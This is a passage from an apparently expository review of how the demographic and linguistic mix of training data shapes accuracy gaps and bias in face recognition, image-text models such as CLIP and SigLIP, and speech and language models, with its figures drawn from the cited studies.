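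A gap between groups can appear even without a generator. JPEG 2000 is a compression format designed by engineers, so it has no training data to skew. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) tested how well four face recognition models matched photos after heavy compression. With JPEG 2000, the difference in error rates between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 3.7 to 6.5 percentage points. For the stronger models, this was about ten times the difference for uncompressed photos. Some of the gap may come from how the recognition models were trained, but the compression made it worse.

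Bayes' rule also suggests a remedy other than retraining, which is to give the program more information so that the prior matters less. *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting* (2025) describes a method that uses reference photos of the same person when enlarging a face by a factor of 16. The method preserved apparent race in 96% of cases, but it only works if such photos exist, and it would not help to identify a stranger.

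A written description can have a similar effect in models that edit portraits. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found that these models lightened the skin in 72 to 75% of Indian and Black portraits and 44% of white ones. They changed the apparent race in up to 14% of Indian portraits, compared with 1% of white ones. For the model that altered race most, adding a description of the person's visible features to the prompt greatly reduced these changes for Black and Indian people and made almost no difference for white people.

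Such errors would be most serious in police work, where an investigator might run a restored face through a recognition system. Results so far conflict on whether restoration helps. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) found that a diffusion model greatly improved recognition of degraded photos, while *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) found that restoration tools do harm when applied to every image. Both papers call for research into whether the effects differ between demographic groups.

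## Retraining face recognition models on different racial mixes

NIST could only test finished algorithms, without seeing their training data. Several academic teams have trained their own face recognition models to find out how much the training mix contributes to performance gaps between groups. They train one network design on datasets with different shares of each group, then compare the models on the same test photos. They usually train the network from scratch, so no earlier training can make up for a group that the dataset lacks.

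### The usual training set and test

Many of these experiments use BUPT-Balancedface, a dataset of 1.3 million photos of 28,000 celebrities, with 7,000 people in each of four categories: African, Asian, Indian and white (labeled "Caucasian"). *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2019) introduced it along with BUPT-Globalface, which has 2 million photos of 38,000 celebrities in a racial mix that roughly matches the world's population.

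The usual test is Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which has about 10,000 photos of 3,000 people in each of the same categories. For each category, a model has to decide whether each of 6,000 pairs of photos shows one person or two. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

### What balancing gained

Wang and Deng drew four training sets of 12,000 celebrities each from BUPT-Globalface. As the white share rose from 40% to 70%, the African, Asian and Indian shares each fell from 20% to 10%. Accuracy on white faces rose by 1.0 percentage points, to 90.7%, and accuracy on African faces fell by 1.2 points, to 83.0%. Accuracy on Asian and Indian faces fell by only 0.3 and 0.2 points. Changes in this direction would be expected if having fewer training examples of a group lowers accuracy on it, but they are small compared with the 5.5-point gap in accuracy between white and African faces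 after training on the least skewed set.

They also compared models trained on the whole of each dataset. With a standard training objective, in which the network learns to name the person in each photo, balancing cut the accuracy gap between white and African faces from 5.6 points to 2.8. With ArcFace, a stricter objective that forces different people's feature vectors further apart, the gap fell from 3.5 points to 2.2. The ArcFace gap narrowed because accuracy on white faces fell from 97.4% to 96.2%, while accuracy on African faces hardly changed (93.9% and 94.0%). The balanced dataset is about a third smaller, which probably lowered accuracy for everyone.

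*FairTalking-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem in a related task, detecting deepfake videos. It compares detectors trained on a balanced set with detectors trained on an imbalanced one. Each set has 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos, and both have the same number of people and the same mix of deepfake generators. Detectors trained on the balanced set were consistently more accurate and had smaller gaps between groups.

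### Leaving a group out

Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, trained a network on 16 datasets. Fifteen were the possible combinations of the four groups in BUPT-Balancedface, from one group alone to all four together. The table shows the error rate on each group in RFW after training on only the other three groups.

| Group | Error when the group is left out | Error with all four groups |
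|---|---|---|
| African | 17.0% | 5.2% |
| Asian | 14.4% | 5.6% |
| White | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| Indian | 8.0% | 4.5% |

In Wang and Deng's experiment, leaving a group out of the training data hurt accuracy on that group far more than halving its share did. That fits the learning curves of Rolf and colleagues, which are steepest when a group has almost no examples. The datasets that left out a group also had about a quarter fewer photos, but this can't be the main reason for the drop, since accuracy on the remaining groups fell much less.

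The table also helps explain why equal numbers need not give equal accuracy. A model trained without white faces can still learn a lot about them from the other groups, but a model trained without African faces learns much less about those. Kolla and Savadamuthu found that African faces were the least similar to those of other groups, measured by the distances between feature vectors. With 7,000 people from each group, the other groups' photos therefore help the model more with white faces than with African faces.

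These error rates understate the harm because they were calculated with the best threshold for each group, while real deployments need one threshold for everybody. Without African faces in training, average accuracy across the four groups was 91.7% with separate thresholds and 86.6% with a single shared threshold. With all four groups in training, the two figures were almost the same (95.4% and 95.1%). Leaving out a group apparently shifts its similarity scores relative to the other groups', and separate thresholds hide that shift.

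### Skewed mixes that did better than equal shares

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) tested whether equal shares of each racial group are the fairest choice. They drew 89 different mixes from BUPT-Balancedface, each with 5,000 people and 18 photos per person, and trained an ArcFace model on each. They measured bias as the variance of the model's accuracies on the four racial groups in RFW, which is zero if all four are equal. The table shows some of the results. Where it names only one group, the other three share the rest equally.

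| Training mix | African | Asian | White | Indian | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 13.5 |
| 30% African | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 8.2 |
| 60% African | 76.0% | 72.1% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 9.5 |
| 60% white | 70.8% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 75.6% | 20.4 |
| 60% Asian | 68.8% | 69.9% | 77.0% | 72.3% | 9.9 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 0.6 |

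The paper's main example is the mix with 30% African faces, which had a much lower variance than equal shares and almost the same average accuracy. On its own this is weak evidence, because a very similar mix with 28% African faces had a variance of 12.2, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference. The mix with 60% African faces is more convincing evidence, because it had a lower variance than equal shares and no group did worse.

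Lower variance in accuracy between groups is not always an improvement. Training on 25% African and 75% Asian faces produced the most even accuracy, but accuracy was lower for every group than with equal shares, and more than 8 points lower for white faces.

Oddly, accuracy on Asian faces fell when Asian people made up 60% of the training set. A model trained only on Asian faces scored 71.8% on Asian faces, lower than models trained only on African faces (75.0%) or only on white faces (76.4%). Kolla and Savadamuthu got the opposite result using the same dataset and training objective and a similar network. Their accuracy on Asian faces was 89.2% after training only on Asian faces and 78.8% after training only on African faces.

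The results most likely disagree because the two teams prepared the photos differently. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training photos than in the test photos. Kolla and Savadamuthu cropped and aligned every face, which would remove most of that difference. Still, some of the advantage of training on African faces remained. Of Kolla and Savadamuthu's four models trained on a single group, the one trained on African faces had the most even accuracy across groups.

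Gwilliam and colleagues also compared two ways of enlarging a dataset. They started with 2,500 people from each group and 10 photos of each person, then added 12,500 photos from one group, either as five more photos of each existing person or as 1,250 new people. Adding photos of existing people raised accuracy much more than adding new people in all but one comparison. Adding photos of the Indian people already in the dataset improved accuracy on African and white faces about as much as on Indian faces. The number of photos therefore needs balancing as well as the number of people, and BUPT-Balancedface has about 16% fewer photos of Indian people than of white people.

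### Image quality

Kolla and Savadamuthu suggest that African training photos are so useful partly because their quality is higher. An automatic quality score averaged 71.6 for African faces in the training set, 69.3 for white, 68.7 for Indian and 66.6 for Asian. The way Wang and Deng built the dataset may have contributed to these differences. They took most of the photos from an existing collection, MS-Celeb-1M, but found only about 2,000 Indian and 5,000 Asian people there and downloaded the rest from Google.

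The African photos in RFW scored highest for image quality, so quality does not explain why African faces still had more errors than white ones after balanced training. Kolla and Savadamuthu acknowledge that the scoring program may also be biased. But poor image quality may reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. When Wang and Deng blurred the test photos or added noise to them, the gap between white and African faces widened, even for models trained on the balanced dataset.

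### Balancing women and men

*Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero et al., 2020) found that a network trained on equal numbers of women and men was still less accurate on women. A follow-up, *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, 2020), varied the gender mix over 42 training runs, using two datasets and three training objectives.

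The table shows results for the most accurate combination, tested on mugshot-style photos. Each training set had 22,499 people and about 1.9 million photos. The figures are the share of same-person photo pairs that the model recognized when it wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs showing different people.

| Women in training data | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
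| 0% | 99.5% | 94.9% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| 25% | 99.2% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| 75% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| 100% | 90.9% | 97.7% | 94.8% | 98.4% |

The performance gap between men and women was smallest when 75% of the training data showed women. (The paper's abstract says a mostly male dataset minimizes the gap, but its tables and conclusion show the reverse for this combination.) Even then, the model performed slightly better on men. Raising the share of women from 50% to 75% narrowed the gap mainly by making the model worse on men.

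Balancing a dataset by removing data can also hurt the group it is meant to help. With one training objective, training on the full dataset, which had about twice as many photos of men as of women, gave slightly higher accuracy on both white and Black women than training with the extra men removed. With the standard objective, however, removing the extra men improved accuracy for both sexes in every test.

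### Hair, lighting and visible skin

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reviews later work in which researchers at the same university and its partner looked for other causes of the gender gap. Hair covers more of the face in many women's photos. In the mugshot-style collection, the face took up 25 to 45% of most women's images and 45 to 70% of most men's.

The researchers masked every photo to show only the area where women's faces are usually visible, then paired each woman's photo with a man's that showed a similar part of the face. Among white and Black people, the false non-match rate for women was then as low as the rate for men, or slightly lower. The network had still been trained on far fewer women than men, so that imbalance was probably not the main cause of women's higher rate in the original photos.

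Women still had more false matches. The review attributes this to women's faces being more alike, based on the network's feature vectors for different women being closer together. This argument is partly circular, since a network that had learned mostly from men might produce similar vectors even for women who look quite different. The earlier retraining provides better evidence, because pairs of different women still had higher similarity scores than pairs of different men after gender-balanced training.

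The review found no clear effect of face width, face height or skin tone. In the skin tone test, pairs of Black men whose photos were close to causing a false match had about the same mix of skin tones as ordinary pairs. *Lights, Camera, Matching* did narrow a demographic gap by controlling brightness, which is different from skin tone.

### The network itself

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, kept the gender mix equal and changed the network instead. They trained 29 architectures (arrangements of a network's layers and connections) with various training objectives and settings, in 355 runs. For each test photo, they counted how many photos of other people the model placed closer to it than the nearest photo of the same person. They compared the average counts for women and men to get a measure called rank disparity.

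The disparity varied widely between models, and accuracy predicted it poorly. Among reasonably accurate models, the correlation between error and disparity was only 0.11 on one dataset and 0.29 on the other. Dooley and colleagues then used an automated search to find designs that were both accurate and fair. On one dataset, the best had an error rate of 3.7% and a disparity of 0.23, compared with 5.5% and 0.38 for Swin, a well-known architecture. The new designs also had smaller racial gaps on RFW, although the search had measured disparity only by gender.

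These differences cannot come from the training mix, which was the same for every model trained on a given dataset. But Dooley and colleagues go too far in saying that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". They never varied the mix, so their results do not show whether architecture matters more than data. Some architectures also gave quite different results when retrained from another random starting point.

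### Equal shares of broad categories

A dataset with equal racial shares can still be unbalanced within each racial category. Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes*, labelled the people in RFW by traits such as nose shape and eyelid type. They compared a model trained on a skewed dataset with one trained on the racially balanced BUPT-Balancedface. The second model had a slightly smaller overall spread in accuracy across traits, but its gap between people with narrow and wide noses was larger, at 3.8 points compared with 2.2. The two models also differed in architecture and training objective, so something other than balancing may have widened the gap, but balancing did not remove it.

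*Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that developers should describe each person by continuous scores instead of a single ethnic label, and balance datasets along those scores. Its experiments retrain one network on subsets chosen in different ways, including at random, to test whether it matters which members of a group a developer removes.

The test set has the same weakness. Kolla and Savadamuthu estimated that women make up 1.6% of the African people in RFW, compared with 26 to 32% of the other groups. All these experiments therefore measure accuracy on African faces almost entirely on men. If African women are harder for these models to recognize, as women usually are, the true racial gap is larger than the reported one.

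### Whether academic datasets are good enough

A commercial developer could object that these datasets are too small and noisy to support any conclusions about its products. The objection is strong against the study by Gwilliam and colleagues, whose models were trained on only 90,000 photos and were correct about 75% of the time. A racial mix that works best for such a weak model may not be best for a more accurate one.

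Kolla and Savadamuthu's sixteenth dataset, MS1MV3, has about 5 million photos of 91,000 people and is 76% white. The model trained on it was more accurate on every group than the one trained on BUPT-Balancedface, including Indian people, who make up only 2.6% of MS1MV3. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 2.6 percentage points for both models. But the MS1MV3 model's errors were less equal in relative terms, with its highest error rate 3.7 times its lowest, compared with 1.9 times for the balanced dataset's model. MS1MV3 and the test set, RFW, both come from MS-Celeb-1M, so the model may have trained on some of the people it was tested on, which would inflate its accuracy.

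The review reports that training on Glint-360K, a newer and larger dataset, raised overall accuracy but left the same demographic differences. None of these experiments used a balanced dataset as large as the biggest skewed ones, so balance might reduce these differences more at that scale.

Labeling errors are also a problem. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, which still trains its models on BUPT-Balancedface, reports that RFW placed a few people in more than one ethnic group. Errors in training labels can do more damage. Albiero and colleagues found that a model trained with one combination of dataset and objective recognized almost nobody in a test on difficult web photos. A training set with the same number of people and far fewer photos, but cleaner labels, worked far better. Random errors would mostly make real differences between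 training mixes harder to detect, whereas the unequal photo quality in BUPT-Balancedface could create false ones.

A more serious limitation is that accuracy on RFW is the wrong measure for many commercial uses. NIST found the largest gaps between groups in false matches, at thresholds where a model might match one pair of strangers in 100,000 or a million. RFW has only a few thousand pairs of strangers per group, too few to measure such rare errors, so a model could be about equally accurate across groups on RFW and still have a large gap in false matches.

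Kolla and Savadamuthu compared the thresholds that each group needed to keep false matches at one in 1,000. After balanced training, the four thresholds were similar. After training on MS1MV3, white faces could have a more lenient threshold than the others, so a single threshold would have produced fewer false matches among white people. Balancing may therefore do more to reduce unequal false matches than one would expect from the accuracy figures, but the test would have to be repeated with millions of pairs to find out whether this holds at the thresholds that police and border agencies use.

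## Image-text models trained on web data

Researchers could vary the racial mix in the face recognition experiments because somebody had labelled every person in the training data. Developers of CLIP and similar models usually have no such labels, since they train on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images, very few of which come with a record of who is in them.

### How CLIP learns from captions

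CLIP consists of two neural networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training compares every image in a batch of captioned images with every caption, then adjusts both networks so that each image's vector becomes more similar to its own caption's vector and less similar to those of the other captions.

The finished model can sort images into categories that nobody trained it on, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A user writes a caption for each possible answer, and the model chooses the one most similar to the image. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, give the formula that turns similarities into probabilities:

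probability of caption k = exp(s_k / T) ÷ the sum of exp(s_j / T) over all captions j

Here s_k is the similarity between the image and caption k, and T is a number learned in training that sets how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose a photo of a car with nobody in view has a similarity of 0.22 with "man" and 0.20 with "woman", and T is 0.02. The model then gives "man" a probability of 73%. A slight tendency for cars and men to appear together on the web could produce this difference in similarity.

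Several of the experiments below use SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP. It treats each combination of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question but otherwise works the same way.

### Where the demographic mix comes from

LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train many CLIP models, contains 400 million image-text pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Its creators removed duplicates, low-quality entries and pairs whose text did not fit the image. They did not set a target for any demographic group, so the demographic mix depends on who publishes photos online, what they write beside them and which pairs pass the filters.

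Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, estimated the geographic mix of three such datasets from place names in the English captions of images of 20 common things, such as houses and flags. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the images, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). Images whose captions don't name a place could have a different mix.

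Developers can indirectly change the geographic mix through the languages they keep. Basu and colleagues found that South America's share was 26.4% among Spanish captions. Many developers keep only English captions, which removes most of the web's image-text pairs. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* that English made up about 35% of a nearly unfiltered collection of 100 billion pairs.

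### The LAION-400M audit

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the 91% of the dataset that was still online when they downloaded it. A detection program drew 276.8 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

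To label gender, they had three existing vision-language models classify 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. They selected 100,000 boxes, on nearly all of which the three models agreed, and used most of them to train a faster classifier for the full dataset. The classifier matched 97% of the labels on boxes held back from training, but these were mostly clear cases. On two other datasets, its accuracy was 95% and 90%.

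For race, they first searched captions for words associated with each of seven groups, then again kept only the boxes on which the three models agreed. Two people checked the final labels on 648 images. The classifier agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other (0.638 versus 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Perceived race is partly subjective, so even a perfect classifier could not have done much better.

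About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. About 28% showed White people, four times as many as showed Black people, the next largest group. More than half the boxes had no clear racial label, so these figures don't give the racial makeup of everyone in the dataset.

Girrbach and colleagues also searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the dataset. The share of people labelled as Middle Eastern was about three times as high in the matching images as in the whole dataset, and the share of Black people was about one and a half times as high. Men's share was 57% higher, and white and East Asian people's shares were 22% lower.

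### From the captions to the model

The researchers then tested whether these patterns predict what models learn. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "client", they calculated what proportion of the images with that word in their captions showed women, leaving out images that showed both sexes or neither. They compared this proportion with CLIP's bias for the word, meaning how much more similar the word's vector was to photos of women than to photos of men.

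A straight line fitted to the data explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on which photos the researchers used to measure it. The fit was best for photos from LAION-400M itself. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, a straight line explained 63% and 64% of the variation in how often the generated people were women. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of a larger LAION collection, which the researchers expected to be similar to LAION-400M.

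These figures measure how well the training data predicts which words a model links more strongly to women or men than other words. They do not measure how well it predicts the strength of those links, because the fit would be just as good if a model doubled every association in its data. The common summary that the data predicts 60 to 70% of gender bias omits this distinction.

The result is also a correlation. The CLIP models learned only from captioned images, so their associations must come largely from that data, but perhaps not from the word counts in this test. "Sailor" might lean male partly because of captions about ships or uniforms that never use the word. Researchers would have to retrain the model to find out whether changing the counts would change its associations. Girrbach and colleagues found the results for race inconclusive, because too few of the words occurred with people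 who weren't white.

Newer models that answer questions about images can also make unfounded guesses about people. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, tested eight of them with photos of faces, asking about things like the person's job, health or likelihood of being a threat. Where the photo could not support an answer, Llama-3.2-Vision still gave one 99% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-5.2. Rates of unfavorable answers usually differed little between groups, by 0.2 to 6.2 percentage points on average. The test did not compare different mixes of training data, so it cannot show where these differences came from.

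All of this evidence concerns association bias, not accuracy.

### Household objects in rich and poor homes

Evidence on accuracy comes mainly from photos of everyday objects. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested five commercial systems and one trained on public data. They used Dollar Street, a collection of photos from 264 homes in 54 countries, with each household's income recorded. They counted a system as correct if human judges thought any of its top five guesses matched the object.

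The systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate on photos from households with incomes under $50 a month than on photos from households with incomes over $3,500. They were at least 15 points less accurate on photos from Somalia or Burkina Faso than on photos from the United States. All six systems classified a bar of soap in a Nepali home as food.

DeVries and colleagues suggested two causes in the training data. Popular image datasets had few photos from Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia, and their creators had usually searched for images with English words. Searching for "wedding" in English finds different scenes than searching for the same word in Hindi. Like other audits of finished systems, their audit could not show how much each cause contributed.

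### English-only and global training data

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested how limiting training data to English affects accuracy. They trained SigLIP models on English image-text pairs only, on pairs in all languages, or on pairs in all languages with the captions translated into English. They trained three models for each condition, all with the same design, and each model processed 10 billion pairs. The table shows average accuracy.

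| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street objects | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet photos | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption for a photo (COCO) | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

The English filter improves results on the last two tests, which use mostly Western photos, so a developer who looked only at those would miss that it worsens landmark recognition. An English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, while a model trained on all languages identified it correctly.

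On Dollar Street, the English-only model was correct for 29.9% of photos from the poorest households and 62.4% from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points. This is good evidence that the training mix affects accuracy, since the two models had the same design and amount of training. However, the global data removed only about a sixth of the gap, and accuracy fell for photos from North America and Europe. The gaps look much larger than those from 2019 because Pouget and colleagues counted only the model's first guess and grouped incomes differently, so they do not show that the problem has grown.

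The experiment also varied the order of the data. All the models in the next table were trained on the same total number of pairs. In the last three rows, five-sixths of the training used English pairs and one-sixth used translated global pairs.

| Training | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Global only | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Both mixed throughout | 46.4% | 70.3% |
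| English first, then global | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Global first, then English | 44.8% | 70.9% |

The data used last in training had a large effect. Finishing with global data raised landmark accuracy as much as mixing it in throughout, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by almost 2 points. Starting with global data and finishing with English data kept a small advantage on landmarks without lowering ImageNet accuracy. The effects of skewed pretraining can therefore persist after later training, though a short final stage changes the results considerably.

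### Larger datasets and newer models

Collecting more web data has done little on its own to narrow the income gap. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion different image-text pairs, repeating the smaller sets so that every model saw 100 billion in total. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion different pairs reduced the Dollar Street gap from 32.5 points to 29.0 for the smallest model. The gap rose from 29.7 to 30.4 for the middle-sized model and barely changed for the largest, from 32.2 to 32.1. The researchers conclude that scale reduces disparities, but their results support this better for world regions than for income. On GeoDE, the gap between regions fell for all three models, with a drop from 3.6 points to 2.7 for the largest.

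Larger datasets helped models learn about less common places. One model's accuracy at identifying where Dollar Street photos were taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7% when it was trained on 100 billion different image-text pairs instead of 10 billion. Filtering for quality can have the opposite effect. When Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to select 5 billion "high-quality" English pairs, their model did better on Western tests and worse on culturally diverse ones than a model trained on a random English sample of the same size.

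Better model designs have not closed the accuracy gap between income groups. *STAMP* (2026) compared image models with different architectures on 1,600 Dollar Street photos. Models that did better overall were more accurate for every income group, but their accuracy rose by more points on photos from richer households.

Part of the gap may come from the test's labels. Dollar Street often names an object by its function, so the correct answer for pots that keep food cool may be "refrigerator", as DeVries and colleagues noted. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) cites a straw mat labelled "bed", and adds a second label with the object's usual name. Under the original label, a model that correctly identifies the straw mat is marked wrong. More training photos would not fix such errors, which could help explain why the gap has changed so little.

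Gaps also appear in questions about everyday culture. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 95% of image questions about China correctly and 67% of those about Algeria. Models tended to do better on regions that are common in public training data. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, so its high score for China would fit this pattern, but nobody retrained the model to test whether the training data caused it.

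### Balancing a billion image-text pairs

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran the most thorough test of dataset balancing in CLIP, focusing on gender and occupation. They measured association bias between the two and representation bias, a general tendency such as preferring "man" to "woman" for photos that contain no evidence of either.

Their balancing method, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), gives each training pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. Let s be 1 for a photo of a woman and 0 for a photo of a man, and let y be 1 if the pair involves a certain occupation and 0 otherwise. If the target is equal numbers of each sex, the weights must satisfy two conditions, within a small tolerance:

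average of q × (s − 0.5) = 0

average of q × (s − 0.5) × y = 0, for every occupation

The first condition makes women and men equally common overall, and the second makes them equally common within each occupation. Suppose a dataset has 300 photos of men, 60 of them pilots, and 240 photos of women, 20 of them pilots. M4 could keep all the photos of women, 20 of the 60 male pilots and 220 of the 240 other men. That removes 11% of the data and leaves 240 photos of each sex, including 20 pilots each. M4 looks for weights that meet the conditions while keeping all photos at as close to the same rate as possible. If it cannot meet every condition, it allows small violations.

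The researchers inferred gender and occupation automatically from images and captions, and M4 kept about 90% of the pairs. A model trained on the balanced data might still link pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines occur with men elsewhere in the data. To deal with such indirect links, the researchers made a second balanced version, in which M4 also removed the correlation between gender and a list of related things, such as computers and briefcases, which they call proxies.

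The researchers trained more than 150 models on 1 billion image-text pairs each, varying model size, vector length and when in training the model received balanced data. To measure each model's overall lean toward "man" or "woman", they compared the probabilities it gave the two words on 8,000 ImageNet photos. Training longer on the original data did not remove the lean, but balancing the data reduced it, and balancing the proxies as well often reduced it further. The data used last had the most influence, and using balanced data for only the final 10% of training corrected most of the lean.

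Links between gender and occupation changed more slowly. They weakened in proportion to the time spent training on balanced data, whether that training came first or last, so a short final stage had little effect. This may be because one overall shift can correct a general lean toward one gender, while links to occupations are spread across many words and visual features. Balancing the proxies made these links harder to remove, probably because M4 could not satisfy so many conditions at once. None of the balancing made the models significantly worse at recognizing whether a photo showed a man or a woman.

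Balancing improved the models' classification on average but worsened their retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both effects to the photos that M4 removed, many of which showed people. Few ImageNet images show people, but more than 40% of the examples in the COCO retrieval test do. The models were therefore trained on fewer photos of the kind that matters for retrieval.

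The loss did not appear when they trained SigLIP on 10 billion examples after filtering out pairs whose text did not fit the image. With balancing, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO photos whose caption was among the model's top five choices rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. The largest gap between women and men for any occupation shrank by less than a third, from 38.8 points to 29.9 on FairFace photos and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of more varied photos.

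The researchers concluded that balancing the data helps but is not enough to make a model behave fairly in use. They recommend balancing from the start of training and combining this with other methods, such as correcting the finished model.

Google DeepMind later used these filters in a released model, SigLIP 2. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report that the original SigLIP chose "men" over "women" for random images about 85.5% of the time, compared with about 57% for SigLIP 2. Balancing may not explain the whole change, because the new model also had a different training method and more multilingual data. But more data alone probably doesn't explain it, since the preference for "male" stayed near 85% in the models that Wang and colleagues trained on unbalanced data, even with 100 billion different image-text pairs.

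SigLIP 2 was also more accurate on Dollar Street overall (55.2%, up from 52.1%), but Tschannen and colleagues found little or no narrowing of the gap between income groups. This is unsurprising because balancing gender and occupation does not add photos of poor households.

### Why a correlation can survive balancing

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, examine why a model can remain biased even after developers have removed a correlation from its training data. They study joint balancing, which makes an attribute Z, such as gender, statistically independent of the answer Y. Each example receives the weight:

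weight = P(Y) × P(Z) ÷ P(Y, Z)

In CelebA, 24% of women and 2% of men are blond. If the dataset had equal numbers of women and men, 12% of people in it would be blond women and 1% would be blond men, making 13% blond overall. A blond man's weight would then be 0.13 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 6.5, and a blond woman's would be 0.13 × 0.5 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.54. Weighting everyone this way makes hair color statistically independent of gender.

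Whether this also fixes the model depends on the causal graph, a diagram of which factors influence which others. Schrouff and colleagues tested several graphs with pictures of handwritten digits. The models had to decide whether a digit was small or large, and each picture contained colored noise that was correlated with the answer. The researchers tested the models on pictures without the misleading correlations.

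| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Color correlated with the answer | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced, but with a second misleading cue | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, but color also depends on the digit | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well when color was the only problem. In the third row, each picture also had a green cross whose position was correlated with both the answer and the color. After color was balanced, the model could still use the cross as a shortcut. The links between pilots, cockpits and men could cause the same problem in CLIP.

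In the last row, the noise was one color, say blue, if the digit was large or a second attribute was present, and red otherwise. The researchers balanced the attribute against the answer, but every red training picture still contained a small digit. The model could keep using color, and it would then fail on large digits with red noise, which appeared only in the test. Something similar could happen with photos of people if clothing depends on both gender and occupation.

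Balancing can also create a new correlation when the input causes the answer, as when the text of a product review determines whether readers find it helpful. Suppose one type of product gets more "helpful" votes for reasons unrelated to its reviews. Balancing the votes changes which reviews remain for each type, so the content of the reviews becomes correlated with product type. In an experiment with Amazon reviews, joint balancing made the model fairer, but its accuracy on the kind of data it was trained on was 57.4%, compared with 65.8% for a model trained with only the votes balanced.

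The causal graph is rarely known for real photos. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognize blond hair in CelebA, and balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, while overall accuracy was 83.9%. Pretraining on ImageNet raised both figures but did not clearly reduce the difference in error rates between women and men. When they trained a model on the original data with a penalty for predictions that depended on gender, worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%. They took this as a sign that another factor was correlated with both gender and hair color, and suggested balancing all known factors at once, as M4 can. But in the CLIP experiments, adding more factors made the links between gender and occupation harder to remove.

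## Languages and dialects that are scarce in training data

Software can usually detect the language of text and speech, so researchers can compare how much data a model had in each language with how well it performs in that language. Developers of image-text models, by contrast, rarely know who appears in their training photos.

### How unevenly the data is spread

Most languages have very little text online. Chang, Arnett and colleagues gathered text in 1,572 languages from 24 collections for *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023). Only 252 had at least 1.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 28 had at least a billion.

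Speech data is also skewed toward English. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Almost two-thirds of the audio was English speech with English transcripts, while 117,000 hours covered 96 other languages. The rest paired speech in other languages with English translations.

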